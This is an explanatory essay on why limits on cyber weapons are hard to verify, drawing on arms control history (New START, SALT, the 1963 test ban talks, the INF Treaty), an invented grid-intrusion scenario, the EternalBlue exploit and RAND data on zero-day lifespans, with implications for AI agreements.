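# Why limits on cyber weapons are hard to verify, and what that means for agreements on AI

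## What checking an arms limit involves

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. The most detailed agreements concern nuclear missiles. Under New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads and 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and could inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). No treaty sets a comparable numerical limit on cyber weapons, the software and skills a state uses to break into another's computers to spy on them, disrupt them or destroy their data. States have signed many texts on cyberspace since the 1990s. Most simply reaffirm that international law applies there, according to the online course *Cyber arms control* from nonproliferation-elearning.eu, which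 surveys agreements up to 2018.

New START expired in February 2026, and for the first time in decades no treaty between Washington and Moscow caps their long-range nuclear forces, as the arms control podcasters Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). So politics can end a limit that both sides know how to check. Cyber weapons have a more basic problem, because nobody has settled what an inspector would count. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for artificial intelligence. AI is also software, so any such guardrail raises the same problem of how one government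 could tell whether the other was complying.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information on what a party to an agreement does, and verification means judging from that information and other evidence whether the party keeps the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the process into five parts. The treaty's language defines what counts as compliance. Monitoring systems gather data, and analysts sort and compare it. Political leaders then judge whether the findings amount to a violation, and governments decide how to respond. The judgment is more political than technical, because the evidence is nearly always somewhat ambiguous and someone has to decide how much ambiguity the country can accept.

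The wording of a limit matters as much as the instruments used to check it. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012. They did not agree on which warheads counted, so each side chose what to include in the number it declared. The ceiling applied only on that day, so neither side could violate it earlier. For most of those years, American and Russian inspectors still visited missile bases under the START treaty of 1991, but their findings could not settle whether either side was complying with the Moscow Treaty.

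Governments have three main ways of monitoring. The first is called national technical means: a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment, which work from outside the other state's territory. Under SALT I, the US–Soviet agreements of 1972, each side used its satellites to watch the other's missile silos and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits satellites with making that deal possible, since similar talks on a freeze had failed in 1964, when neither side could yet monitor the other well enough from above. *The technology of verification* (1985), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, observes that intelligence services use these same instruments for their other work. States would run them with or without a treaty. States have also been reluctant to say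 what the term covers. SIPRI found that the treaties of the period carefully defined even obscure items but left "national technical means" undefined.

Declarations are the second way to check a limit. Under START, the parties gave each other lists of their weapons, with numbers and locations, and notified each other when weapons moved between declared sites. A list gives the other side specific claims to check, though it proves nothing by itself.

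The third method is on-site inspection. A START inspection team could arrive at short notice, choose a deployed missile and confirm that it carried no more warheads than the list stated. In New START's first eleven months, the United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17, and the two exchanged over 1,700 notifications. The methods reinforce one another because a government hiding missiles would have to conceal them from satellites, falsify the list and keep inspectors away from them, consistently and for years. The Congressional Research Service adds that such concealment costs money and may leave the government less sure that the hidden weapons would work. These methods don't give certainty, but the usual standard, adequate verification, requires only that a state can detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond.

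### What a cyber capability consists of

Unlike a missile, which is an object, a cyber capability is a combination of things, some of which are not objects. It needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit, which is the code or technique that uses it. It also needs a payload, which is the part of the code that produces the intended effect, and a means of delivering the exploit. Finally, it needs access to the particular target and operators skilled enough to get and keep that access.

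An invented case shows how the parts fit together, following the order of the "cyber kill chain", a model of intrusion from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Suppose that one state's intelligence service wants to be able to cut the power in a port city in another state. Three operators spend a month on reconnaissance. They learn which programs the city's electricity company runs from job advertisements and a supplier's brochure, and the name of one of its engineers from a conference program. Their service already knows of a flaw in how the company's document reader handles a certain kind of embedded image. The reader's maker does not know of the flaw, so no fix exists; this is called a zero-day. A programmer writes an exploit that uses the flaw to run the service's commands, and hides it in a PDF that looks like a price list.

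The engineer receives the PDF in an e-mail sent in the supplier's name. She opens it and sees a price list, while in the background a small program installs itself and contacts a rented server abroad. The program has only her access rights on the network. Over the following weeks the operators obtain an administrator's password, move from the office machines to the ones that control the substations, and study how the switches there behave. Then they write the payload, a program that opens the circuit breakers on a signal and wipes the control computers. They install it and leave it dormant. Eight months later the maker of the PDF reader finds the flaw and issues an update, which makes the exploit useless against any company that installs the update. The operators still have the password, though, and the payload is still in place. When a crisis comes, their government gives the order and they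 use the payload to cut the city's power.

Until that order was given, an observer of the attacking state would have seen only people at desks. Any evidence, perhaps a login at an odd hour or an unfamiliar program, was inside the electricity company, and the company had to find it. A spy who wanted only to read the company's mail would have taken nearly all the same steps, because the payload came last. Even a state that plans only to strike back after an attack has to study its adversary's systems beforehand, as nonproliferation-elearning.eu notes, so a defensive policy looks much like an offensive one from outside. Much of the equipment is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The company's own technicians control distant machines with programs much like the one the intruders installed. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons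 of similar impact because a warship is large and hard to mistake for a civilian vessel.

### Limits on what states have and on what they do

An agreement could limit capabilities or behavior. A capability-based limit restricts what a state may build, hold or export, such as New START's ceiling on warheads. A behavior-based limit restricts what a state may do, such as the 1907 Hague Convention's ban on bombing undefended cities from the air. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* predicts that future negotiators will work on both capabilities that states can monitor well enough to restrain and behaviors that could escalate a crisis.

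To check a capability-based limit, a state needs evidence from before anyone uses the weapon, such as stocks, factories and tests. It also needs an agreed unit of measurement, and none exists for cyber tools. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, find it unclear how anyone would measure, compare or categorize them. Some definitions classify malware by the attacker's chosen target, purpose and intended damage. Reinhold and Reuter object that an assessor can apply these only after somebody has used the malware, which is too late for a limit meant to prevent its use. They prefer to assess measurable technical features of the software. That may give a workable definition, but the assessor would have to see the software, and a state that shows an exploit to a rival risks losing the use of it.

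Some agreements avoid the need for a technical definition. The ban on blinding lasers applies to laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), count it a success so far. A similar rule could not have been applied in the port city until the operators wrote the payload, however, because there was no design to judge before then.

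A behavior-based limit needs different evidence, showing that the act took place, that the rule covers it, and who did it. Establishing who carried out or ordered a cyber operation is called attribution. A blackout is easy to notice, but it is hard to tell who caused it, and all the evidence arrives after the damage. Even knowing who was responsible may not be enough to preserve restraint. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed, although nobody doubted whose aircraft they were. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states struggle to keep rules they can break by accident. They also find that rules permitting a weapon only in some circumstances have held up worse in war than complete bans. A rule that allowed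 hacking but put power grids off limits would be one of these weaker rules.

### The transparency–security trade-off

States could in principle check an arms limit by inspecting each other, but they seldom do, and Coe and Vaynman try to explain why. If a military base may contain banned missiles, for example, inspectors who have to stay at the gate cannot reassure anyone, because the missiles could be in any hangar. Inspectors who may open every door will find out whether the missiles are there, but they will also learn where the fuel is, when the guards change and which radar is broken. Their government could then attack the base more effectively. An acceptable inspection has to reveal enough to show whether the limit is being kept without revealing too much that would help an attacker, and sometimes no such inspection is possible.

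Their model puts this in terms of τ, the probability that monitoring exposes an attempt to cheat before it succeeds. There is a lowest τ at which cheating stops being worthwhile, and a highest τ at which the inspecting state still prefers keeping the deal to exploiting what it has learned. Where outside observation alone falls short, a deal is possible only if the lowest value does not exceed the highest. For a state that admits no inspectors, the lowest value comes from this condition (with the gain from a new weapon shortened here to G):

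δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is a cheat's expected gain. λ is the chance that one round of secret effort produces the weapon, G is the advantage of having it compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, which is the chance that the cheating is detected multiplied by S, the surplus that the agreement creates. S is also the most that the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. A weapon therefore needs closer monitoring if a state can build it quickly and it would change the balance of power.

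One assumption in the bracket suits missiles better than exploits. The model treats success as public, because a newly armed state wants its rival to know. A state that reveals an exploit invites its rival to fix the flaw, so it has reason to keep quiet, and detection then rests on the monitors alone. (Some of the gain disappears as well, since it is hard to bargain with a weapon one cannot show.)

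The severity of the trade-off depends on the item and its surroundings. Plants that make nuclear material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can learn what they need there without seeing much else. Turning the material into bombs is quick, small-scale work that could go on at many military bases. Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the programs also handled his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. In principle, a neutral monitor who reported only whether Iraq complied would have removed the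 difficulty, but the teams the CIA penetrated already worked for the United Nations.

Coe and Vaynman call this trade-off the main impediment to arms control, and say that the arms races they study make up almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of this arming the trade-off caused. Lamberth and Scharre give more weight to military value. They argue that states have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more terrible, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. On that view, a government might reject a limit on cyber weapons even if it could verify the limit perfectly. Coe and Vaynman would answer that even a state bent on superiority should want it at the lowest cost. That is a good argument about missile fleets, but probably a weaker one about a few hundred people with computers, because there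 is less money to save.

Arms limits can be compared by asking four questions: what the agreement limits, what can be observed and by whom, how much cheating would matter, and whether detection would come in time to respond. The naval treaties that the great powers signed at Washington and London between the world wars did well on all four. They limited the size, total tonnage and gun caliber of large warships. Spies and newspaper readers could learn of a hull under construction without inspectors. A little excess tonnage might escape notice, but the British Admiralty was satisfied that any large excess would be seen, and a battleship took years to finish, which left time to respond. For the program in the port city's substations, there is no agreed unit to limit, and only the electricity company is in a position to find it. A single copy is enough to matter, and if the company misses it,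 the first warning is the blackout.

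## How much checking is enough: the test ban talks of 1963 and the INF Treaty

Governments that agree verification must be adequate may still disagree about how much they need to be able to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about this for years while trying to ban nuclear tests. They and Britain stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated in Geneva, but in August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. The talks continued, and by early 1963 Moscow was offering at most three inspections a year on its territory, while Washington wanted seven.

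### Three inspections or seven

The dispute was about underground tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect a test in the air or the sea, but the seismographs of the time could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union has many earthquakes, especially around Kamchatka in the far east and Tashkent in Central Asia, so every year there would be tremors the Americans could not explain. They wanted to choose some of these and send a team to each site. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that the Americans also believed a state could hide underground tests below five kilotons, but it argues that better seismology had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

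Both sides repeatedly changed the number of inspections they proposed. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three in reply. Moscow withdrew that offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, renewed it in December 1962 because he believed Washington had come down to between two and four. His belief came from two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in regions where earthquakes are rare.

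Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that eight to ten inspections was a large cut from the twelve to twenty he had previously wanted. He promised to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors traveled to a site. He also conceded that a suspicious tremor might come from beside a secret military installation, and could say only that the two governments would find some arrangement. Khrushchev had proposed three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil as a partial substitute for inspectors. Kennedy answered that the proposed locations were outside the main earthquake zones. Stations there would help detect more tremors but do little to show which were earthquakes, and the unidentified tremors were the ones that called for inspection.

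In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors took a compromise to Khrushchev, reportedly 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. But when the final round opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections at all. The negotiators turned to a narrower ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, and initialed it ten days later. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors on Soviet territory, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, but it also let both countries keep testing underground. In the month the treaty was ready for signature, American agencies began preparing a series of larger underground explosions.

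Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure, seven inspections or three, came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A rough calculation shows why the science could not settle the number. If seismographs left 70 tremors a year unexplained (an invented figure) and one of them was a secret test, seven random inspections would have a 10 percent chance of finding it, and three would have about 4 percent. If ten of the 70 were tests, seven inspections would have a 68 percent chance of catching at least one, and three would have 37 percent. Real inspectors would do better than chance, because they would first check tremors in regions without earthquakes. Either quota would probably miss a single test, but even three inspections would make a long series of tests risky. The choice between the quotas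 therefore depends heavily on whether one or two tests would harm the other side.

### Adequate verification

As early as 1965, some in the US arms control community argued that satellites and other remote instruments could "adequately" verify limits on missile launchers without on-site inspections, according to a declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. "Adequate" verification became the official standard for the SALT agreements of the 1970s. A Carter administration report on SALT II, the 1979 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, conceded that some cheating might go undetected. But it held that any violation big enough to alter the nuclear balance "would be discovered in time to make an appropriate response", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*.

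Under this standard, only militarily significant cheating counts, meaning a violation large enough to change the military balance or the outcome of a conflict. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested a certainty nobody could have. They spoke of adequacy instead, and rated their confidence in it from high to very low.

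The officials had to apply the standard in public when the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had tracked Soviet missile tests. The New York Times reported that Harold Brown, the defense secretary, said in April 1979 that it would take about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately". He added that a Soviet program that might violate the pact would take a "period of years" to complete. By this argument, the gap in monitoring was tolerable because it would close before the Soviet Union could gain from a violation.

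Milburn and Watman (1979), in *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, wrote that verification is adequate if it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". They divided a new missile program into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and assumed that the United States could see none of the research. If it had an even chance of detecting each of the other four stages, the chance of missing all four was 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, over a program lasting at least ten years. This calculation assumes that the chance of detecting each stage is independent of the others. A state that deceived the satellites during testing might well deceive them during production too, and the true figure would then be higher than 6 percent. Still, their general point seems sound for large missiles, which have to pass through several visible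 stages before they can be used.

### What the INF inspectors did

The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the new standard was more active and would also reduce the number of ambiguous cases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, put it into practice. The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, nuclear or conventional. By the two governments' own count, the United States had to eliminate 859 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,836, within eighteen months for the shorter-range types and three years for the others.

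Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the talks began in 1981, said in a speech a week after the signing that effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary" (speech in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1988). Carter's officials had meant almost exactly the same thing by "adequate". But access had changed, because the INF Treaty was the first to put American inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors on American soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

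Under the INF Treaty, inspectors visited the declared bases to count the missiles and compare the totals with the lists the two sides had exchanged. They watched crews destroy the missiles and launchers, and returned to confirm that none remained. For years afterwards, they could visit a former base on short notice to check that no missiles had returned. Other inspectors monitored what came out of the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that had alarmed Western Europe. The treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads themselves. Senator Jesse Helms, its leading opponent, complained that the Soviets could mount them on other missiles, and the administration replied that this would take redesign and testing.

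None of this would have found an SS-20 in a barn far from any declared base, as Nitze admitted. He said that only a right to inspect anywhere at any time, with no refusals, would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on its own territory.

US agencies disagreed about how many missiles might be in barns. The Soviets declared 650 SS-20s. The CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600, and raised their figure to 700 after the declaration. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200, according to a newspaper report of February 1988 in the same CIA file. The report relied on unnamed officials, who said the agency's director had refused to lower his estimate under pressure. If he was right, the Soviets could keep at least 350 banned missiles.

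Nitze argued that, whoever was right, hidden missiles would not amount to a significant force without testing, trained troops and maintained bases, and that the Soviets could not provide these without the Americans noticing. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defense secretary, told Helms that he did not know whether the Soviets had hidden 200 missiles, but that any they had hidden would soon become unreliable. The argument is persuasive for a force meant to fight a war. It is weaker for a few missiles meant to threaten a city, because a government making that threat could accept some doubt about whether they would work.

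### Why a ban is easier to check than a ceiling

Until shortly before the treaty, Moscow had proposed that each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles, which would have meant 33 SS-20s. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) doubted whether anyone could verify the treaty but still preferred a complete ban. With a limit of 33, an American who saw an SS-20 on a forest road would have to work out whether it was one of the 33 allowed or an extra one. Under a ban, any SS-20 that remained after the deadline for destruction would be a violation.

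In practice, a ceiling is much harder to verify than a ban. Suppose a ceiling allows 100 mobile missiles and a state has 120. A satellite photograph of one missile would not show whether it was among the permitted 100 or the extra 20. To prove a violation, the monitoring state has to show that 101 different missiles exist at the same time, although they move around and it can never see them all at once. Nitze gave this as the reason START, then still under negotiation, would need inspections of suspect sites as well as those the INF Treaty provided. Negotiators can also gain some of the advantage of a ban by having inspectors fix a tamper-proof tag to each permitted missile. Any missile without a tag is then illegal, so a single sighting of one is enough to prove a violation.

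With a ban in force, a simple formula gives the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose that each hidden missile has a 10 percent chance of being found in a given year, and that finding one has no bearing on whether the others turn up. Each missile then has a 90 percent chance of staying hidden. The chance that all k of them stay hidden is 0.9 multiplied by itself k times, so

chance of finding at least one of k missiles = 1 − 0.9^k

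If each hidden missile has an independent 10 percent chance of being found within a year, the chance of finding at least one is 41 percent for five missiles, 65 percent for ten and about 88 percent for twenty. A monitoring system that misses a single missile nine times in ten will therefore usually expose a force of twenty. The standard works when only large numbers matter, because the violations the system is likely to miss are too small to change anything.

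The formula assumes that each missile would be found or missed independently of the others. If the Soviets had put all twenty missiles in one shed, the chance of finding any would have been closer to 10 percent than to 88. The 10 percent is also a guess, and it may be too high for mobile missiles. According to the 1988 newspaper report, most internal American assessments found very little ability to discover mobile missiles that the Soviets wanted to hide. If the chance of finding each missile in a year were one in a thousand, there would be a 70 percent chance of finding none of 350 hidden missiles that year. Nitze's point about testing and training matters here because a missile that crews take out and practice with is much easier to find than one that stays in a shed.

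### Who decides what is enough

Someone still has to decide what probability of detection is good enough. SIPRI observes that engineers can calculate how likely a network of seismographs is to detect an explosion of a given size, but that no calculation shows whether the likelihood should be 90 percent or 30. A cautious government might insist on 90, while another might reason that a 30 percent risk of exposure would deter most cheats. In the example of the hidden missiles, the same satellites would meet the first government's standard within a year only for a force of 22 or more, but would meet the second's for a force of four.

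In *The Politics of Verification*, a history of the test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that deciding how much checking is enough is a political choice. In Daley's summary of her argument, technical evidence limits the range of plausible answers, because instruments have detection limits and evasion takes resources, and political actors then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They do this by bargaining at home as well as abroad. Gallagher describes how groups with conflicting interests and ideas slowly build coalitions, and finds that the assumptions behind American policy have made stable agreements harder to reach.

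Her case is strong where the two sides of a debate accept the same facts. For example, a state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Daley recounts that opponents of a test ban assumed the digging would be easy and treated any chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a state would risk if caught. Something similar happened with the 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration reported in 1987 that the Soviets had probably broken it. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, conclude that the talks on checking this treaty changed attitudes about Soviet compliance and showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda.

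Politics can also make the standard stricter than military logic requires. Under one proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives, verification would be adequate if it could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. SIPRI found it hard to imagine that such a small share would upset the strategic balance. But that averaged one percent of the stockpile a year, enough for at least 1,000 bombs annually. Brown remarked that a president who called that adequate would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

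Critics of the standard replied that tolerating small violations rewards cheating. Dewey argued that officials in the 1970s had expected the mere possibility of detection to deter the Soviets, and that it had not. His main examples were a new long-range missile, the SS-25, and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, which he said broke the treaty on missile defenses and went unnoticed for about eighteen months. The Americans complained in the commission set up for the purpose, with minimal results, and Moscow faced almost no penalty. Other critics held that a state that overlooks small breaches will not be believed when it objects to a large one. SIPRI answers that demanding perfect compliance leads to more false alarms, and that some critics would accept no evidence at all. As an example, it cites their favorite maxim, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden",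 which is true by definition.

The later history of the INF Treaty gives the critics some support. On-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, which left the treaty vulnerable, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). From 2014 the State Department reported every year that Russia was violating the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Russia acknowledged the missile, the 9M729, but said that it complied, and a senior official put its range at no more than 500 kilometers. One sighting therefore did not settle the matter, because the ban depended on the missile's range, which a photograph does not show. The Moscow Times (2018) carried a proposal that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could judge its range from the size of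 its fuel tanks while Russia covered the rest. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

More sensitive monitoring would probably not have saved the INF Treaty, because American intelligence had found the missile and the two governments had years to act. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no known major failure of detection in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the INF Treaty's, though such a record leaves out failures that nobody has discovered. Dewey's complaint about unpunished violations therefore supports deciding in advance how to respond more than it supports trying to catch every small breach.

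A government applying the standard has to judge three quantities together: the smallest violation that matters, the chance of detecting it, and the time left to respond. If twenty hidden missiles are the smallest force that matters and they take two years to prepare, the formula gives a 98.5 percent chance of finding at least one before they are ready. If they take only a month, and the yearly chance of detection is spread evenly over the year, the chance falls to about 16 percent. A single exploit may be enough to matter, and so may a single very large AI training run, though the run takes longer and leaves more evidence to detect.

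## Why cyber arsenals cannot be counted or inspected: the EternalBlue exploit

For more than five years, the US National Security Agency (NSA) used an exploit called EternalBlue to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. The exploit leaked in 2017, and attackers used it against hospitals and government offices around the world. The history of a secret exploit seldom becomes public in such detail, so EternalBlue can help us examine what an arms inspector could have seen at each stage of a cyber weapon's life.

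### From the NSA to WannaCry

The flaw was in SMBv1, a part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice that came with the fix, explains that an attacker could run code on a machine by sending it specially crafted messages. Unlike the engineer in the port city, victims did not have to open an attachment. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* (2017), a Washington Post report based on interviews with former NSA employees, says some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept the flaw secret, and one former employee called the resulting intelligence "unreal". In the early years the exploit often crashed the computers it attacked, so the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

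Suppose a treaty had limited exploits and inspectors had visited the NSA in 2014. EternalBlue was software on the agency's computers, so it needed no factory or test range and gave off nothing a satellite or seismograph could detect. The approvals may have left written records, but these would also show whom the United States was spying on, and no government would hand them over. Outside the agency, the only likely sign was the crashes EternalBlue caused. Windows computers crash for many reasons, and most owners would have just restarted the machine.

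In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a first batch of the NSA's tools online. It was unclear how the group had obtained them. Prosecutors had charged a former contractor, Harold Martin, with stealing classified data, allegedly including almost the agency's whole library of hacking tools. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison conveys the danger but misses the difficulty of counting. An inspector with a list would notice a missing missile, but the NSA still had all its tools after the theft. A count before and after would have given the same number, even though somebody else now had copies.

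The NSA warned Microsoft once it knew of the theft, and Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. In arms control terms, the United States gave up much of a weapon's value by describing it to a manufacturer. Anyone could tell from the fix that a flaw existed, but not that a government had been using it. In April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue's working code, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. Outsiders could then examine the weapon, but even a novice could use it, so a limit on who held it would have been pointless.

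On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, which combined EternalBlue with code for spreading from machine to machine. It encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil, even though Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier. Disclosing an exploit therefore makes it ineffective only as fast as computer owners install updates. The United States suffered little, partly because its military and many other institutions had replaced their most vulnerable software since the NSA began using the exploit. A leak in 2014 might have done them much more damage.

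### Why a count would mean little

A treaty that capped exploits at 100, for example, would need a way to count them. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, ask how a state could count virtual weapons that it can regenerate endlessly. They add that many of these weapons work only against particular systems. A nuclear warhead would destroy any city it reached, but the payload in the port city's substations would be useless against the next city if the equipment there were different. EternalBlue was valuable because so many organizations ran the same software. Two states with 100 exploits each could therefore differ enormously in strength. Borghard and Lonergan think that the skill of a state's hackers may be easier to gauge, but they doubt that governments could limit skill, which private companies also have.

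Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said that the agency reports about 90 percent of the flaws it discovers to the companies that make the software. Outsiders cannot check this figure without seeing the flaws the agency withholds. The figure also does not show how dangerous the withheld flaws are, and the flaw that EternalBlue exploits was among them for years.

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, identify four established methods of verification: locating items, counting them, measuring them against a threshold, and tracing them through trade. Most of these methods fail for software. A cloud service can split a file among machines in several countries, and only someone with the right password can find a hidden volume, an encrypted area inside what looks like free disk space. Even finding attack software would prove little, because companies hire penetration testers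 to break into their own systems and report the weaknesses, and the testers need working attack tools. Export rules on such software face the same difficulty. Reinhold and Reuter allow an exception for programs built solely for attack, but they note that most attacks, including those that observers attribute to states, use off-the-shelf tools.

Some military technologies have become easier to distinguish from their civilian counterparts. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same kinds of pads. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it asked to inspect the space sites as well, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still left from well-known open pads. The United States could then tell the two apart by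 satellite, without inspectors. Exploits are unlikely to become easier to distinguish in this way, because a penetration tester's copy of EternalBlue can be identical to an intelligence service's copy.

The transparency–security trade-off is also harsher for computers than for nuclear plants. Modern governments use computers for nearly everything, so searching them exposes far more than the item in question. The superpowers faced a milder form of this problem when they tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to wreck it, and the Soviets wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle. Only close inspection could have settled such questions, and the Americans feared what inspectors would learn about their other satellites. All three attempts failed. Bad relations and the military value of the weapons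 also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the technology, and the same uncertainty applies to failed talks on cyber weapons.

### How long an exploit lasts

An inspector would also need the stock to stay the same for a while. The best-known evidence on whether it does comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, which obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a group it calls BUSBY. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) traced these exploits and the flaws they exploit from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended.

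On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after its flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than about eighteen months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of a long life among features such as the kind of flaw or the platform it affected, though their sample may have been too small to reveal any. After finding a usable flaw, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, and they finished 71 percent of the exploits within a month.

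Outsiders seldom found the same flaws. They discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stock in a typical year, and 40 percent over the full fourteen years. Over 90 days, which CyberScoop describes as the usual deadline security researchers give a company to fix a flaw, the share was 0.87 percent.

States have reason to hide their exploits, which can stay usable for a long time, and can quickly replace any they lose. If a state declared 100 exploits in January, several would probably be worthless by December because somebody had published the flaws they relied on or a software update had removed them. The state's programmers could have written each replacement in a few weeks, so the declaration would be out of date even if nobody had cheated.

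Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's rediscovery figures come from a small dataset that may be unusual. The figures also measure how often flaws became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry that a rival agency will find the same flaw and keep quiet about it. Two agencies could have half their exploits in common without any sign of it in RAND's figures.

RAND's data also end in March 2016, before current AI systems could search software for flaws, so its 2017 averages are not reliable estimates for 2026. If defenders used these systems widely, they would probably find more of the flaws that intelligence services are holding, and exploits would not last as long. If the yearly rate of rediscovery rose to 50 percent, a state with 100 exploits would lose about half of them in a year, and any agreed list would become useless sooner. Attackers with the same tools could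 also replace lost exploits faster.

### What happens when an inspector looks

Even a perfect list would be hard to check. Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, argues that inspecting a cyber weapon requires inspecting its code. Once other states know the code, they can patch their systems and update their malware detection software, and the weapon stops working. This applies to the payload as well as the exploit. He adds that because code is easy to copy, store and move, inspectors would need access to a government's entire network, which no state would accept.

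A Soviet officer could show an American inspector an SS-20 missile and still have a working missile afterward. If the NSA had shown EternalBlue to a Russian inspector, Russia could have protected its own computers against the exploit and used it against everybody else's. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament", and an inspection that only one side carried out honestly would come close to that.

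Roguski's argument is strongest against a ceiling, because the permitted weapons must still work after inspectors count them. Under a complete ban on keeping zero-days, it would hardly matter that disclosure ruins them, since that would be the ban's purpose. But inspectors would still have to search the government's entire network for any zero-days the state had not declared. A ban would also deprive intelligence services and police of a way to gather information, and Roguski doubts that states would accept that.

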